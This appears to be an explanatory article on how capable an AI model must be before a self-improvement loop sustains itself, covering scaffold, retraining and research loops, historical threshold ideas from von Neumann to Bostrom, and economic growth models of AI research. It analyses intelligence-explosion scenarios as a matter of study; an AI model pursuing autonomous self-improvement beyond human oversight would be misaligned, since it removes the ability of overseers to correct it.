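# The minimum model capability needed to start a self-sustaining AI improvement loop

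## What a self-improvement loop is, and when one sustains itself

A self-improvement loop is a process in which an AI system does some of the work of making AI better, and the resulting system does the next round of that work. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Many later accounts add a threshold that a system must reach before each improvement enables the next, and hold that a less capable system's attempts to improve AI fade out or do damage.

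For decades no system could attempt a self-improvement loop, but parts of the loop are now routine engineering. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on systems that revise their own outputs, train on data they generated, rewrite the software around them or carry out AI research. Of these papers, 74% date from 2026, which is striking even for a sample that leans towards recent work. How capable a model must be before such a loop sustains itself remains an open question, partly because "sustains itself" can mean at least three different things.

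### The model and what surrounds it

The centre of the loop is a language model, which is a neural network made of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a number attached, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set the weights. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous body of text and other data for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Post-training then refines the model with chosen examples or with rewards for good outputs. Training compute is the amount of calculation that training takes. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

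The base model of a self-improvement loop is the trained model that the loop starts from, including any post-training. Engineers often use the term more narrowly, for a model that has only been pre-trained.

By itself, a model only turns an input into an output. A scaffold is an ordinary program around the model that prompts it, gives it tools and memory, and checks its output. Together they form an agent, which can work towards a goal over many steps. Some developers keep a model's weights private and sell access to the model. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and retrain. Outsiders can rebuild the scaffold around either kind of model, but they have full control of the weights only if the model is open-weight.

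Progress in AI comes partly from more compute and partly from better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a method that halves the compute needed doubles algorithmic efficiency. By one simple measure, the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Such gains matter for self-improvement because an AI system could in principle find them without anyone buying more chips.

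Capability itself is harder to quantify. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which a model scores higher by doing better on harder benchmarks. The scale has no maximum, and a score is meaningful only in comparison with others. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

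The other common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI agent can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This is not how long GPT-5 can work without stopping. Nor does it mean that GPT-5 can do whatever a person does in two hours, since METR uses self-contained tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Its staff also choose and adjust a scaffold for each model, so a time horizon describes the model and scaffold together, not the weights alone.

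### Three loops

Self-improvement loops differ most in what they change.

In a scaffold loop, the model rewrites the prompts, tools and control code around it while its weights stay fixed. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) treats such a system as a pair, (W, C), where W is the frozen weights and C is the code that can change. Rounds can be quick, and people can read every change. But fixed weights plausibly limit the quality that any scaffold the model could build can reach. The paper assumes this limit and does not prove it. It also warns that frozen weights don't imply a loop will soon level off, because a loop that keeps widening the range of programs it can build may improve a great deal before it reaches the limit.

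A retraining loop changes the model's weights. The model produces answers, a verifier picks out the good ones, and training on those answers yields a new version of the model, which produces the next batch. The verifier can be a unit test (a small program that checks whether code works), a mathematical proof checker or another model. Gains persist in the weights, but errors in the self-generated data can persist there too. A similar method, distillation, trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" instead of its own. Bengio and colleagues point out that distillation needs an existing teacher, so it can spread capability but cannot directly advance the best models. To the extent that a loop trains on a stronger model's answers, it is catching up rather than improving itself.

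The research loop is the one most people have in mind when they talk about an intelligence explosion. In this loop, AI systems propose ideas, write code and run experiments to produce a successor model. A round can be slow and very expensive because it may include a whole pre-training run, but it can also change things the other loops don't, such as the model's architecture or training method. AI systems already do parts of this work. Chen and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its model Claude was writing over 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026, while choosing which problems to work on remained the bottleneck.

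The loops overlap in practice. A laboratory's research loop may well contain thousands of retraining runs, and a better scaffold makes an AI a better researcher.

### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

The usual name for all of this is "recursive self-improvement", a term that causes a lot of confusion. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, in a staff note for METR, list three conflicting uses. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others, apply the term whenever a model's capabilities help improve models. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, mean an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and they add that "we are not there yet".

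In the survey *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham (2026) notes that Clark later separated a "maximalist" version, in which an AI autonomously designs its successor, from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speedup in the productivity of AI laboratories. Other definitions are based on how a system improves. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's distinction between weak self-improvement, which optimises performance within a fixed framework and so runs into diminishing returns, and strong self-improvement, which raises the ability to improve.

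So two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has started. Cunningham and colleagues drop it as a technical term and define four others:

- A feedback loop exists when a system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow. Most technologies arguably have one.
- R&D automatability arrives when AI can, on its own, make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. Companies might go on employing people anyway, because of regulation or slow adoption.
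- Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs.
- An intelligence explosion means that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. This is much stricter than Good's usage.

### Three thresholds

These definitions help, but the everyday phrase "a loop that sustains itself" still covers three separate thresholds.

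The lowest bar is the improvement threshold, which a system meets when a typical round leaves it better than it was. Much self-modification fails to meet it. The clearest example is the Self-Taught Optimizer, a scaffold loop that Zelikman and colleagues published in 2024. It starts with a short program, the improver, which uses a language model to optimise other programs. The experimenters then give the improver its own code to optimise. According to the summary in *Dalek* (2026), the same procedure raised average performance from round to round when the model was GPT-4 and lowered it when the model was weaker.

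A loop passes the autonomy threshold if improvement continues once people leave. The threshold is blurry, and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, whose terms appear in the survey by Cunningham, distinguishes several points along it. At "adequacy", machines can just barely keep a sector's output going by themselves. At "parity", removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing all the humans. At "supremacy", productivity would rise if the humans left. Nick Bostrom's "crossover", the point after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work, is a similar marker. Published experiments provide less evidence about autonomy than their titles suggest, because in nearly all the work that Chen and colleagues surveyed, an automatic signal judges each change and people audit the outcome.

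The acceleration threshold is the hardest to meet, because progress has to speed up while outside inputs stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues reject Good's inference that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion. Full automation removes the human from the loop, but it does not stop ideas from getting harder to find, and it does not supply more chips for experiments. If improvements get harder to find faster than the AI researchers get better at finding them, progress will slow down even in a fully automated laboratory.

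A scaffold loop with frozen weights can pass the improvement threshold and run without people for as long as its gains last, yet never accelerate. It might improve its own code every night for a year, then level off just below the limit set by its weights.

The thresholds do not have to be crossed in a fixed order, however. Self-sustaining acceleration is defined with human labour held constant rather than at zero. A company with a fixed staff of a thousand researchers could therefore cross the acceleration threshold while still needing every one of them, if each got more and more out of successive models.

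### A toy multiplier

A numerical example illustrates the difference between a loop that fades out and one that takes off. Suppose people improve a system by 10 points on some scale and then stop. The system uses that gain to produce another in the next round, and so on.

Suppose every 10 points of gain produce 8 more in the next round. The gains are 10, 8, 6.4, 5.12 and so on, which sum to 10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50. The system improves in every round without help, but its total gain never exceeds 50 points. A loop whose gains shrink this way is subcritical. If every 10 points produce 11 instead, the gains are 10, 11, 12.1, 13.3 and so on. The total passes 159 points after ten rounds and 11,000 after fifty, and it has no limit. A loop whose gains grow this way is supercritical. If every 10 points produce exactly 10, the loop is on the boundary, and the system keeps gaining 10 points a round without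 speeding up.

After two rounds, the subcritical loop has gained 18 points and the supercritical one 21. Noisy benchmarks would make the two hard to tell apart, which is a reason not to read much into the first rounds of any self-improvement experiment.

The toy model leaves out time. If each round takes a year, the supercritical loop speeds up indefinitely, but its total is finite on any given date. If each round returns exactly 10 points but takes half as long as the one before, starting from a year, infinitely many rounds fit into two years and the total goes to infinity. That is an intelligence explosion in the strict sense used by Cunningham and colleagues. No physical system would reach infinity, but the case shows that progress can accelerate because rounds get shorter, even if the gain per round stays the same.

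The toy model also assumes a constant return, which is surely wrong. Suppose the return is 11 through the fifth gain and 8 after that. Progress accelerates at first, then slows, and the total levels off at about 120 points. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a "growth spurt" and give a simple example of how one can end. If the low-level code that runs calculations on the chips is at 50% efficiency, AI can improve it by at most a factor of two.

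The return may depend on the model's skill, and the Self-Taught Optimizer is evidence that it does. The reliability of the verifier also matters. Chen and colleagues find that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger when the verifier's signal is better, with formal proof checkers ranking highest and a model's assessment of its own work ranking lowest. The compute available for experiments, the difficulty of the remaining ideas and the amount of work that people still do could also affect the return.

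If model skill matters much more than the rest of the system, the threshold is a capability level. In principle, it could be stated as an ECI score, and anyone who downloaded an open-weight model above that score could start a self-sustaining loop. If the rest matters as much, the threshold depends on the whole system, and the same model could sustain a loop inside a company with a hundred thousand chips but not in a university department.

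## Early accounts of a critical size and a crossover point

Researchers proposed thresholds for self-improvement long before they had language models to test them on, and they disagreed about what to measure. One counted the parts in a machine. Others measured how many new ideas a mind produces for each idea it receives, how a machine's skill compares with that of human designers, or how much of the work of improving a machine is done by the machine itself. Of these measures, only skill relative to human designers is clearly a level of capability.

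### Von Neumann's critical size

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann began to study a puzzle about machines that build machines. A machine tool makes things simpler than itself, but living organisms reproduce without getting simpler, and some lineages become more complex over many generations. Arthur Burks edited and completed von Neumann's work on the puzzle, which was published after von Neumann's death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

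Von Neumann's explanation was that automata have a "critical size", a minimum number of parts. An automaton below this size can build only automata less complex than itself, while one above it can build equally or more complex ones, and the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive". *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) quotes the main passages.

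Von Neumann used the number of parts only as a stand-in for "complication", by which he meant the difficulty of what an object can do, however simple it looks. He had no precise definition of complication.

Von Neumann worked out how a machine above the complexity threshold could operate. His automaton sits in a large container of loose parts and carries a tape that describes it. One component reads the tape and assembles whatever it describes, another copies the tape without interpreting it, and a controller puts the copy into the new machine. If the tape describes all of these components, the offspring can reproduce too. Replication alone was not the hard part, since crystals also replicate. But if the tape also describes some further device, the offspring will have that device and pass it on, so a lineage can accumulate improvements.

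Von Neumann's critical size determines whether improvement is possible, not how fast it happens. Every bacterium is above it, yet evolution took billions of years to get from bacteria to engineers. His claim also depends heavily on the condition "if properly arranged." In the terms used earlier, his critical size is closest to the improvement threshold.

Zhang and colleagues, who propose an analogous "introspection threshold" for language models, suggest that description length could quantify von Neumann's threshold for self-reproducing automata. By this measure, however, a program would gain little complexity by improving itself. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reports a proof by Matt Mahoney that the description length of a self-improving program grows no faster than log n, where n is the number of rounds. This is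 because the first version and the number n are enough to specify the nth version. After a million rounds, n takes only about 20 bits to write down.

Description length is a poor measure of ability. A chess program that learns by playing against itself, with its random choices fixed in advance, can improve from very weak to superhuman play while gaining almost no description length. Von Neumann's phrase "the potentiality to do things" is closer to what matters, but nobody has a unit for measuring it.

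### Turing's atomic pile

Turing (1950) compared the threshold to the critical size of an atomic pile, the early name for a nuclear reactor. He was discussing Lady Lovelace's objection that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. On that view, a machine responds to an idea someone injects and then falls quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. Similarly, a neutron entering a small pile from outside causes a disturbance that dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile.

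Turing thought human minds showed something similar. Most are "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A small proportion are supercritical and may turn one idea into a whole theory. Animals' minds seemed to him clearly subcritical. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical, but left the question open. He acknowledged that these were not convincing arguments and called them "recitations tending to produce belief".

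The physics behind the comparison is still useful because it shows why size matters. Neutrons escape through a pile's surface, and a larger pile has less surface relative to its volume, so the same uranium can be subcritical in a small pile and supercritical in a large one. If self-improvement resembles a pile in this respect, a model's capability alone would not determine whether it is above the threshold, just as the properties of a single brick of uranium do not determine whether the pile is critical.

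The ratio also changes smoothly, and a mind just below the threshold would already look very productive. If each idea leads on average to k others, with k below 1, the sum from the toy multiplier gives 1/(1 − k) ideas in total, which is 10 at k = 0.9 and 100 at k = 0.99.

Turing's supercritical mind does not improve itself, however. Its ideas multiply while the mind stays as it was.

### Comparisons with human designers

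I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) added the idea that machines could design better machines. Good defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity, and therefore at designing machines.

Good's argument doesn't depend on most of his definition. A machine that excelled at designing AI systems but was terrible at poetry would fit the argument just as well. Good thought the level he described was sufficient, but later readers often treat it as the minimum.

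Good also compared the machine with individuals, while Salamon (2011), writing for the Singularity Institute, which studied the risks of advanced AI, compared it with a team. She suggested that a feedback loop may start once an AI is better at AI design than the programmers who brought it to that point. Her condition is narrower than Good's because it covers only one kind of work, but the AI has to outperform a whole team at it. The threshold also rises with the size of the team, so it is much lower for an AI system from a three-person start-up than for an identical system from a laboratory with a thousand researchers.

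In 1966, Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, predicted that a rapid evolutionary process would begin once programs had "a genuine capacity for self-improvement" (quoted in Yampolskiy). This is nearly circular, since it defines the threshold for self-improvement as the capacity for self-improvement.

All these accounts assume that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design the next system, a premise that the philosopher David Chalmers later made explicit and called the proportionality thesis. As Yampolskiy summarises the argument based on this thesis, if one AI can produce a slightly more capable AI, and that one can do the same, then superintelligence arrives after enough generations.

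The argument depends almost entirely on the thesis. If each generation is 10% better than the last, the fiftieth successor is about 117 times as capable as the original. If the gains start at 10% and halve each time, the loop is subcritical, and no system is ever more than about 21% better than the original. So showing that an AI and each of its successors can build a better system isn't enough to establish that the loop is self-sustaining.

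### Does the loop need more than human ability?

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, asked whether there is a level of capability, which he called "universality", at which a program can improve itself without limit. The record at the time was discouraging. Douglas Lenat's programs AM and Eurisko, which came closest to the kind of learning that researchers wanted, worked well at first and then stalled. Chimpanzees can also learn, but they will never build an AI as capable as themselves.

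Hall's best evidence for unlimited self-improvement was science. Individual scientists have limited memories and lifespans and get stuck in their ways, but the scientific community as a whole has shown no obvious ceiling. He concluded that AIs must reach the level of research scientists and form a community before self-improvement has unlimited scope. He expected a slower takeoff as a result.

Hall's threshold combines a level of skill with a number of minds. He put the skill level at an IQ of about 140, but this figure is shaky. He supported it by noting that roughly 1% of people become scientists or engineers, and he conceded that IQ tests don't measure the ability to innovate.

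Yampolskiy's survey mentions that some have made a stronger claim, that self-improvement needs "hyperhuman capability" to get going. A system would then need superhuman ability to start the process that was supposed to produce it. The survey cites only one paper for this claim, Hall's "Engineering utopia" (2008). The claim may be closer to Hall's 2007 position than it sounds, since a community of research scientists can do more than any one person.

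Yampolskiy offers some support for the pessimistic view, suggesting that a system might need exponentially more intelligence to understand itself as it grows more complex. A squirrel can't understand how its own brain works. Human programmers have access to their own source code, in the form of DNA, but still don't know how it gives rise to their intelligence.

This is often not a serious obstacle, because improvement can happen without self-understanding. The copying component in von Neumann's automaton duplicates the tape without interpreting it. Evolution produced human brains without understanding anything. Machine learning adjusts weights that nobody can fully interpret.

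The Catch-22 also assumes that self-improvement is the only way past human level. People could instead use ordinary engineering to take a system past that level, or run ten thousand copies of a human-level system. Yampolskiy says the minimum intelligence needed to start self-improvement is unknown. He guesses that it is around human level but does not rule out a lower one.

### Seed AI and the multiplication factor

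Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, built his account around a "seed AI", a system that might start well below human level. Zhang and colleagues summarize its defining property as the ability to expand its own capacity to improve, which is strong self-improvement in Yampolskiy's sense. A seed AI could be worse than people at most things, provided it was good at the work needed to improve itself.

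Yampolskiy points out that nobody knows the smallest program that could start a self-sustaining improvement loop. If it were very small, a brute-force search through possible programs might find it. Reaching the threshold would then depend more on luck and computing power than on engineering skill.

Yudkowsky used a number from reactor physics, the effective neutron multiplication factor, to describe when a seed AI would take off. This factor, the k in Turing's comparison, is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the previous generation. The AI equivalent is the number of further improvements of similar size that each improvement makes possible.

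His main example was Chicago Pile-1, the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built layer by layer in 1942. A few more layers of the same material turned a fading reaction into a growing one. The pile reached a factor of only about 1.0006, but that was enough for the reaction to double roughly every two minutes.

The example shows that a small change in a system can lead to a completely different outcome, but not that the outcome arrives quickly. At k = 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,155 generations. A generation in the pile averaged around a tenth of a second, so doubling took about two minutes. An AI system could cross the same threshold without anyone caring, because doubling would take a little over three years if each round of improvement took a day, and almost 580 years if each round took six months.

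k does not have to stay constant either. According to Yampolskiy, Yudkowsky later described three progressively steeper trajectories, which he named "fizzle", "combust" and "explode". He also considered the possibility that reinvesting intelligence brings only logarithmic returns. For example, a system that starts with a million units of improvement would get back the natural logarithm of that number, or 13.8 units. Reinvesting those would return 2.6 units, then 1.0, after which there would be nothing left to reinvest.

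A similar real case is a program that optimises other programs for speed. Yampolskiy gives illustrative figures for running such a program on its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more it stops improving. The program optimises faster, but it still can't find the optimisations it missed before.

### Bostrom's equation and the crossover

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, separated how hard someone tries to improve a system from how hard the system is to improve. The rate of improvement equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, writes this as

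dI/dt = O/R

where I is intelligence, O is optimization power and R is recalcitrance. He notes that Bostrom gives no units for any of them. The equation is a way of organising the question, and it can't yield a forecast until someone supplies the quantities.

Bostrom's crossover is the point at which an AI system contributes more to its own improvement than outside effort does. Benthall models the simplest case as O = αI + β, where O is the total effort, β is the constant effort from outside, and αI is the system's own effort, which grows in proportion to its intelligence, I. Crossover comes when αI exceeds β.

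Suppose, with made-up numbers, that β = 10, α = 1 and the system starts at I = 1. At first it supplies 1 of the 11 units of effort. It reaches crossover at I = 10, where it supplies half the effort, and at I = 100 it supplies 91%. Recalcitrance starts at 10 in every case, so initial progress is always 1.1 points a year.

| Recalcitrance | Time to crossover | Progress at crossover (points a year) | Progress at I = 100 (points a year) |
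|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as capability rises (10/I) | 1.7 years | 20 | 1,100 |
| Stays constant (10) | 6.0 years | 2 | 11 |
| Rises roughly in step (I + 9) | 8.4 years | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| Rises with the square (10I²) | 193 years | 0.02 | 0.001 |

If recalcitrance falls, capability goes to infinity after about 2.4 years, which is an intelligence explosion in the strict sense. Constant recalcitrance leads to exponential growth, which is self-sustaining acceleration, but capability always remains finite.

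In the other two cases, the system passes the crossover point but progress does not speed up. When recalcitrance rises in proportion to capability, the system eventually does nearly all the work, and progress is slightly slower than when people did it. When recalcitrance rises with the square of capability, the system does 91% of the work at I = 100, and progress is a thousand times slower than at the start.

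Crossover is neither necessary nor sufficient for progress to accelerate. Because outside effort is constant and the system's own effort is proportional to its capability, a 1% rise in capability increases total effort by 1% times the system's share of that effort. At crossover the share is one half, so total effort rises by 0.5%, and progress speeds up only if the same rise in capability increases recalcitrance by less than 0.5%. With constant recalcitrance, progress speeds up even before crossover, when people still supply most of the effort.

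Crossover also does not correspond to a particular capability level. If the outside team were four times as large, the same system would reach crossover at I = 40. If everyone stopped working on it, it would be past crossover immediately, however weak it was, as is an old optimisation program left running with nobody working on it.

Benthall used the case where recalcitrance rises linearly to argue that an explosion isn't inevitable. In that case, growth approaches a steady rate instead of becoming exponential. (He says it approaches the rate from below, but it can also approach it from above, as in the third row of the table.) Recalcitrance could plausibly rise because ideas get harder to find.

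He then tried to show that recalcitrance is high for one important task, prediction. His model considers four ways that a system that updates its beliefs on evidence might improve its predictions. It can calculate more accurately until its calculations are perfect, and faster until it reaches the limit of its hardware. It can't intelligently choose better starting assumptions, because in this model intelligence means learning from data. It can get better data, but only by interacting with the world, so the improvement it can make internally is limited.

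Benthall's argument shows that those limits exist, but it is weak because a loop could run for a long time before reaching them. Language models are trained to predict text, and the 700-fold fall in training time since GPT-2 shows how much room there was for improvement at that task. His point about data is harder to dismiss, because it means the return depends on the system's surroundings as well as on the system. He conceded that none of this was a decisive argument against an intelligence explosion.

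### Sharp or gradual onset

Critics doubted that there was any reason to expect the fast transition that the equation allows. The economist Robin Hanson debated this at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008. Hanson argued that companies that make tools also use tools, so tools can help improve one another in a loop. Such loops are found throughout the economy, yet no toolmaker has used one to take over the world. He also cited the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who hoped to build a set of computer tools that would rapidly improve itself. Engelbart's tools were extremely useful, but they did not lead to runaway improvement.

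Yudkowsky replied that these loops leave out the most important component. Engelbart's tools helped people work, but the human brains that did most of the thinking stayed the same. An AI that rewrites its own intelligence would have no such fixed part.

Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on Bostrom's book in 2014, gave an example of how the effect of an improvement depends on how much of the developer's work the product does. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so the next one arrives about 0.05% sooner. If Google's products did nearly everything for its employees, the same 10% improvement would make them almost 10% more productive.

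Hanson's toolmakers are at the low end of this scale, and Yudkowsky's seed AI is at the high end. Yudkowsky was right that the feedback could be far stronger for AI than for a computer mouse, but the arithmetic doesn't imply a jump from one end to the other. A system that does 5% of AI research could later do 10%, then 30%, with the feedback getting stronger at each step.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued similarly in 2018 that before there is an AI that is great at self-improvement, there will probably be one that is mediocre at it. The mediocre one would still be useful, so people would build it and use it to speed up research. Progress would already be fast when the great self-improver arrived, and its advantage over the next-best system would be smaller.

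One reply appeals to evolution. Hall points out that humans and chimpanzees have almost the same genes, yet humans spread across the planet while chimpanzees are endangered. He infers that our ancestors crossed some "mental watershed". If a small biological change made such a large difference, a small change to an AI system might too. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so there was easy progress left to make. He argues that AI developers are trying to make their systems useful at every stage, so they would be unlikely to miss such large gains for long.

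This seems mostly right, but it depends on developers being able to see the gains. Bostrom suggested that a system might lack only one key insight, and that finding it would produce a leap. A fair objection raised in Grace's reading group is that such cases seem rare on a large scale, and that one could tell the same story about any technology. Such a leap remains possible, but there is not much evidence for it.

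Bostrom also thought that recalcitrance might be low around human level, because a new AI could quickly acquire more hardware or read the whole internet. Grace's group found this unconvincing because developers would probably have used both resources before their AI reached that level. The history of language models supports the objection, at least for reading, since they acquired their abilities by training on enormous amounts of text.

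It is also unclear how much extra effort speeds up progress. Bostrom expected a promising project to attract a surge of money and talent before crossover. Grace looked at the effect of extra funding on renewable energy, a case she picked before she knew the results. Government funding rose steeply around 1980, but the measures of technical progress she found showed little sign of the increase, and some were almost straight lines. One example is weak evidence, but it illustrates how far O in the equation can rise without an obvious change in the outcome.

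Part of the dispute was over the separate question of whether a single project could outgrow the rest of the world. Even a large AI project might get most of its improvements by trading with others. Yampolskiy reports Hall's view that an AI would do better to earn money and buy hardware or software than to improve itself, because it could not compete with a company like Intel at making chips. Such a project might never reach crossover, even during very fast growth. If other AI projects were growing too, the outside effort β would rise along with the system's own. The AI sector as a whole could therefore accelerate even if Hanson is right that no single project would take over.

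### Which claims need a discontinuity

A gradual rise in capability can cross a sharp threshold. Fermi's pile grew one layer at a time, and its multiplication factor, k, rose gradually past 1. Similarly, as a self-improving system becomes more capable, its k can rise smoothly from 0.99 to 1.01, which changes the long-run outcome from a finite gain to unlimited growth. Christiano's mediocre self-improvers are compatible with such a threshold, since they could be the systems at k = 0.9.

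A smooth approach to the critical point would give a sign in advance, because the system would amplify outside improvements more and more as k neared 1. With k = 0.9, a steady supply of outside improvements eventually yields 10 times as much total improvement as those improvements would alone, and with k = 0.99 it yields 100 times as much. Fermi's team used this kind of amplification to predict the layer at which the pile would become critical. People watching an AI system might get a similar warning if k rises little during each round and they measure the right thing. Slow rounds weaken the warning, because the full amplification takes many rounds to appear.

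Good's argument does not require a discontinuity either. It relies on something like Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which could hold for a machine that improved very gradually. Bostrom's crossover is smooth by construction. In the example above, progress changes no more abruptly at I = 10 than at I = 9.

Some more specific claims do need a discontinuity. One is that an AI system will go from negligible help with AI research to explosive self-improvement with no useful intermediate stage. Another is that a small project could overtake the rest of the world before anyone else had a comparable system. Either would require something to make capability or the return on effort jump, such as the discovery of a missing insight, a large stock of unused hardware or a mental watershed like the one Hall inferred from human evolution.

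Gradual improvement isn't necessarily safe or slow, though. In the first row of the table, there are no sudden jumps, yet the system goes from doing a minority of the work to infinite capability in about eight months.

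## The condition for self-sustaining acceleration in growth models

In Bostrom's equation, whether progress speeds up depends on how fast recalcitrance rises, but Bostrom gave no way to measure it. Economists have spent decades measuring a similar quantity, the extra research needed to keep a technology improving at the same rate. Applied to AI, their models give an exact condition for self-sustaining acceleration, but nobody knows the values in it with any precision.

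### The Jones equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation behind most of these models in 1995, to explain the growth of whole economies. For AI research it reads

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

where A is algorithmic efficiency, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much progress increases with more researchers. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the progress made in a year. If λ is less than 1, progress less than doubles because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta, unrelated to the β in Benthall's version of Bostrom's equation) describes how much harder it gets to find new ideas. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage improvement shrinks.

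Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

g = δ L^λ A^(−β)

With a fixed team and β above zero, growth slows as A rises. This is the usual pattern. Steady progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has required more and more researchers, as Chan, Winter and colleagues point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

To keep g constant, labour must grow fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. A 1% rise in A lowers g by about β%, and a 1% rise in L raises it by about λ%, so each 1% of growth in labour can sustain λ/β percent growth in efficiency. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, r. When efficiency and research inputs both grow exponentially, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) use this fact in *Estimating Idea Production*, which makes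 it possible to estimate r without knowing λ or β.

### Replacing the researchers with AI

Better algorithms do not create more human researchers, but they can create more AI researchers. Suppose AI systems do all the research, using a fixed amount of computing power, K. If they become twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, expresses this by making labour equal to compute times efficiency, or L = KA. Substituting this into the Jones equation gives

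dA/dt = δ K^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and the growth rate becomes

g = δ K^λ A^(λ−β)

Since K is fixed, growth speeds up as A rises only if λ is greater than β. In other words, r has to be greater than 1. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. It passes 1 at the same point but otherwise takes different values.)

Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows three cases with β = 1. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent estimate Chan and colleagues use for the training efficiency of language models.

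| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 1.23 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 29 months | 4.5 months | 1.3 months |
| Time for ten doublings | 11.4 years | 3.8 years | 2.2 years |
| Long-run behaviour | Slows down, without a ceiling | Steady exponential growth | Infinite after 2.9 years |

In the Jones model, the loop slows down when r is below 1 but never stops, so it is a bit misleading to say, as people often do, that it "fizzles out". At r = 0.7, efficiency still improves a thousandfold in a little over eleven years, without human help or new chips. In the toy multiplier, by contrast, a subcritical loop could never gain more than a fixed total.

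The infinity in the last column also calls for caution, because Ord shows that progress can accelerate forever without becoming infinite at any finite time. For example, if A grows at a rate proportional to A log A, rather than to a power of A, it eventually outgrows every exponential but stays finite. Ord also shows that reaching infinity requires the time for each round of the loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. Frontier training runs can take three months or more, so a real loop would probably reach a minimum round time first. The condition r > 1 is therefore better evidence for self-sustaining acceleration than for an intelligence explosion in the strict sense.

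A more basic problem is that L = KA holds exactly if A measures the efficiency of running AI systems, but the available estimates measure the efficiency of training them. Cheaper training gives a laboratory a more capable AI researcher for the same money, rather than more copies of the old one. Chan and colleagues get the same equation by assuming that doubling training efficiency is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". Ord describes the result as a model of an efficiency or labour explosion, and regards it as something like a lower bound because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

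### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast research output and research effort have grown. If efficiency triples every year and effort also triples, r is 1. If effort only doubles, r is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6. The estimate therefore depends heavily on what counts as research effort.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho found returns of about 1.25 for software in areas including computer vision and computer chess, according to the summary in *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation. Google DeepMind researchers derived the same condition in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They considered the evidence inconclusive but thought it plausible that r was high enough. Cunningham and colleagues cite the work by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, along with a 2025 report on the same question by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for Forethought, a research organisation,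 as evidence that software progress does not accelerate without additional feedback, such as AI labour.

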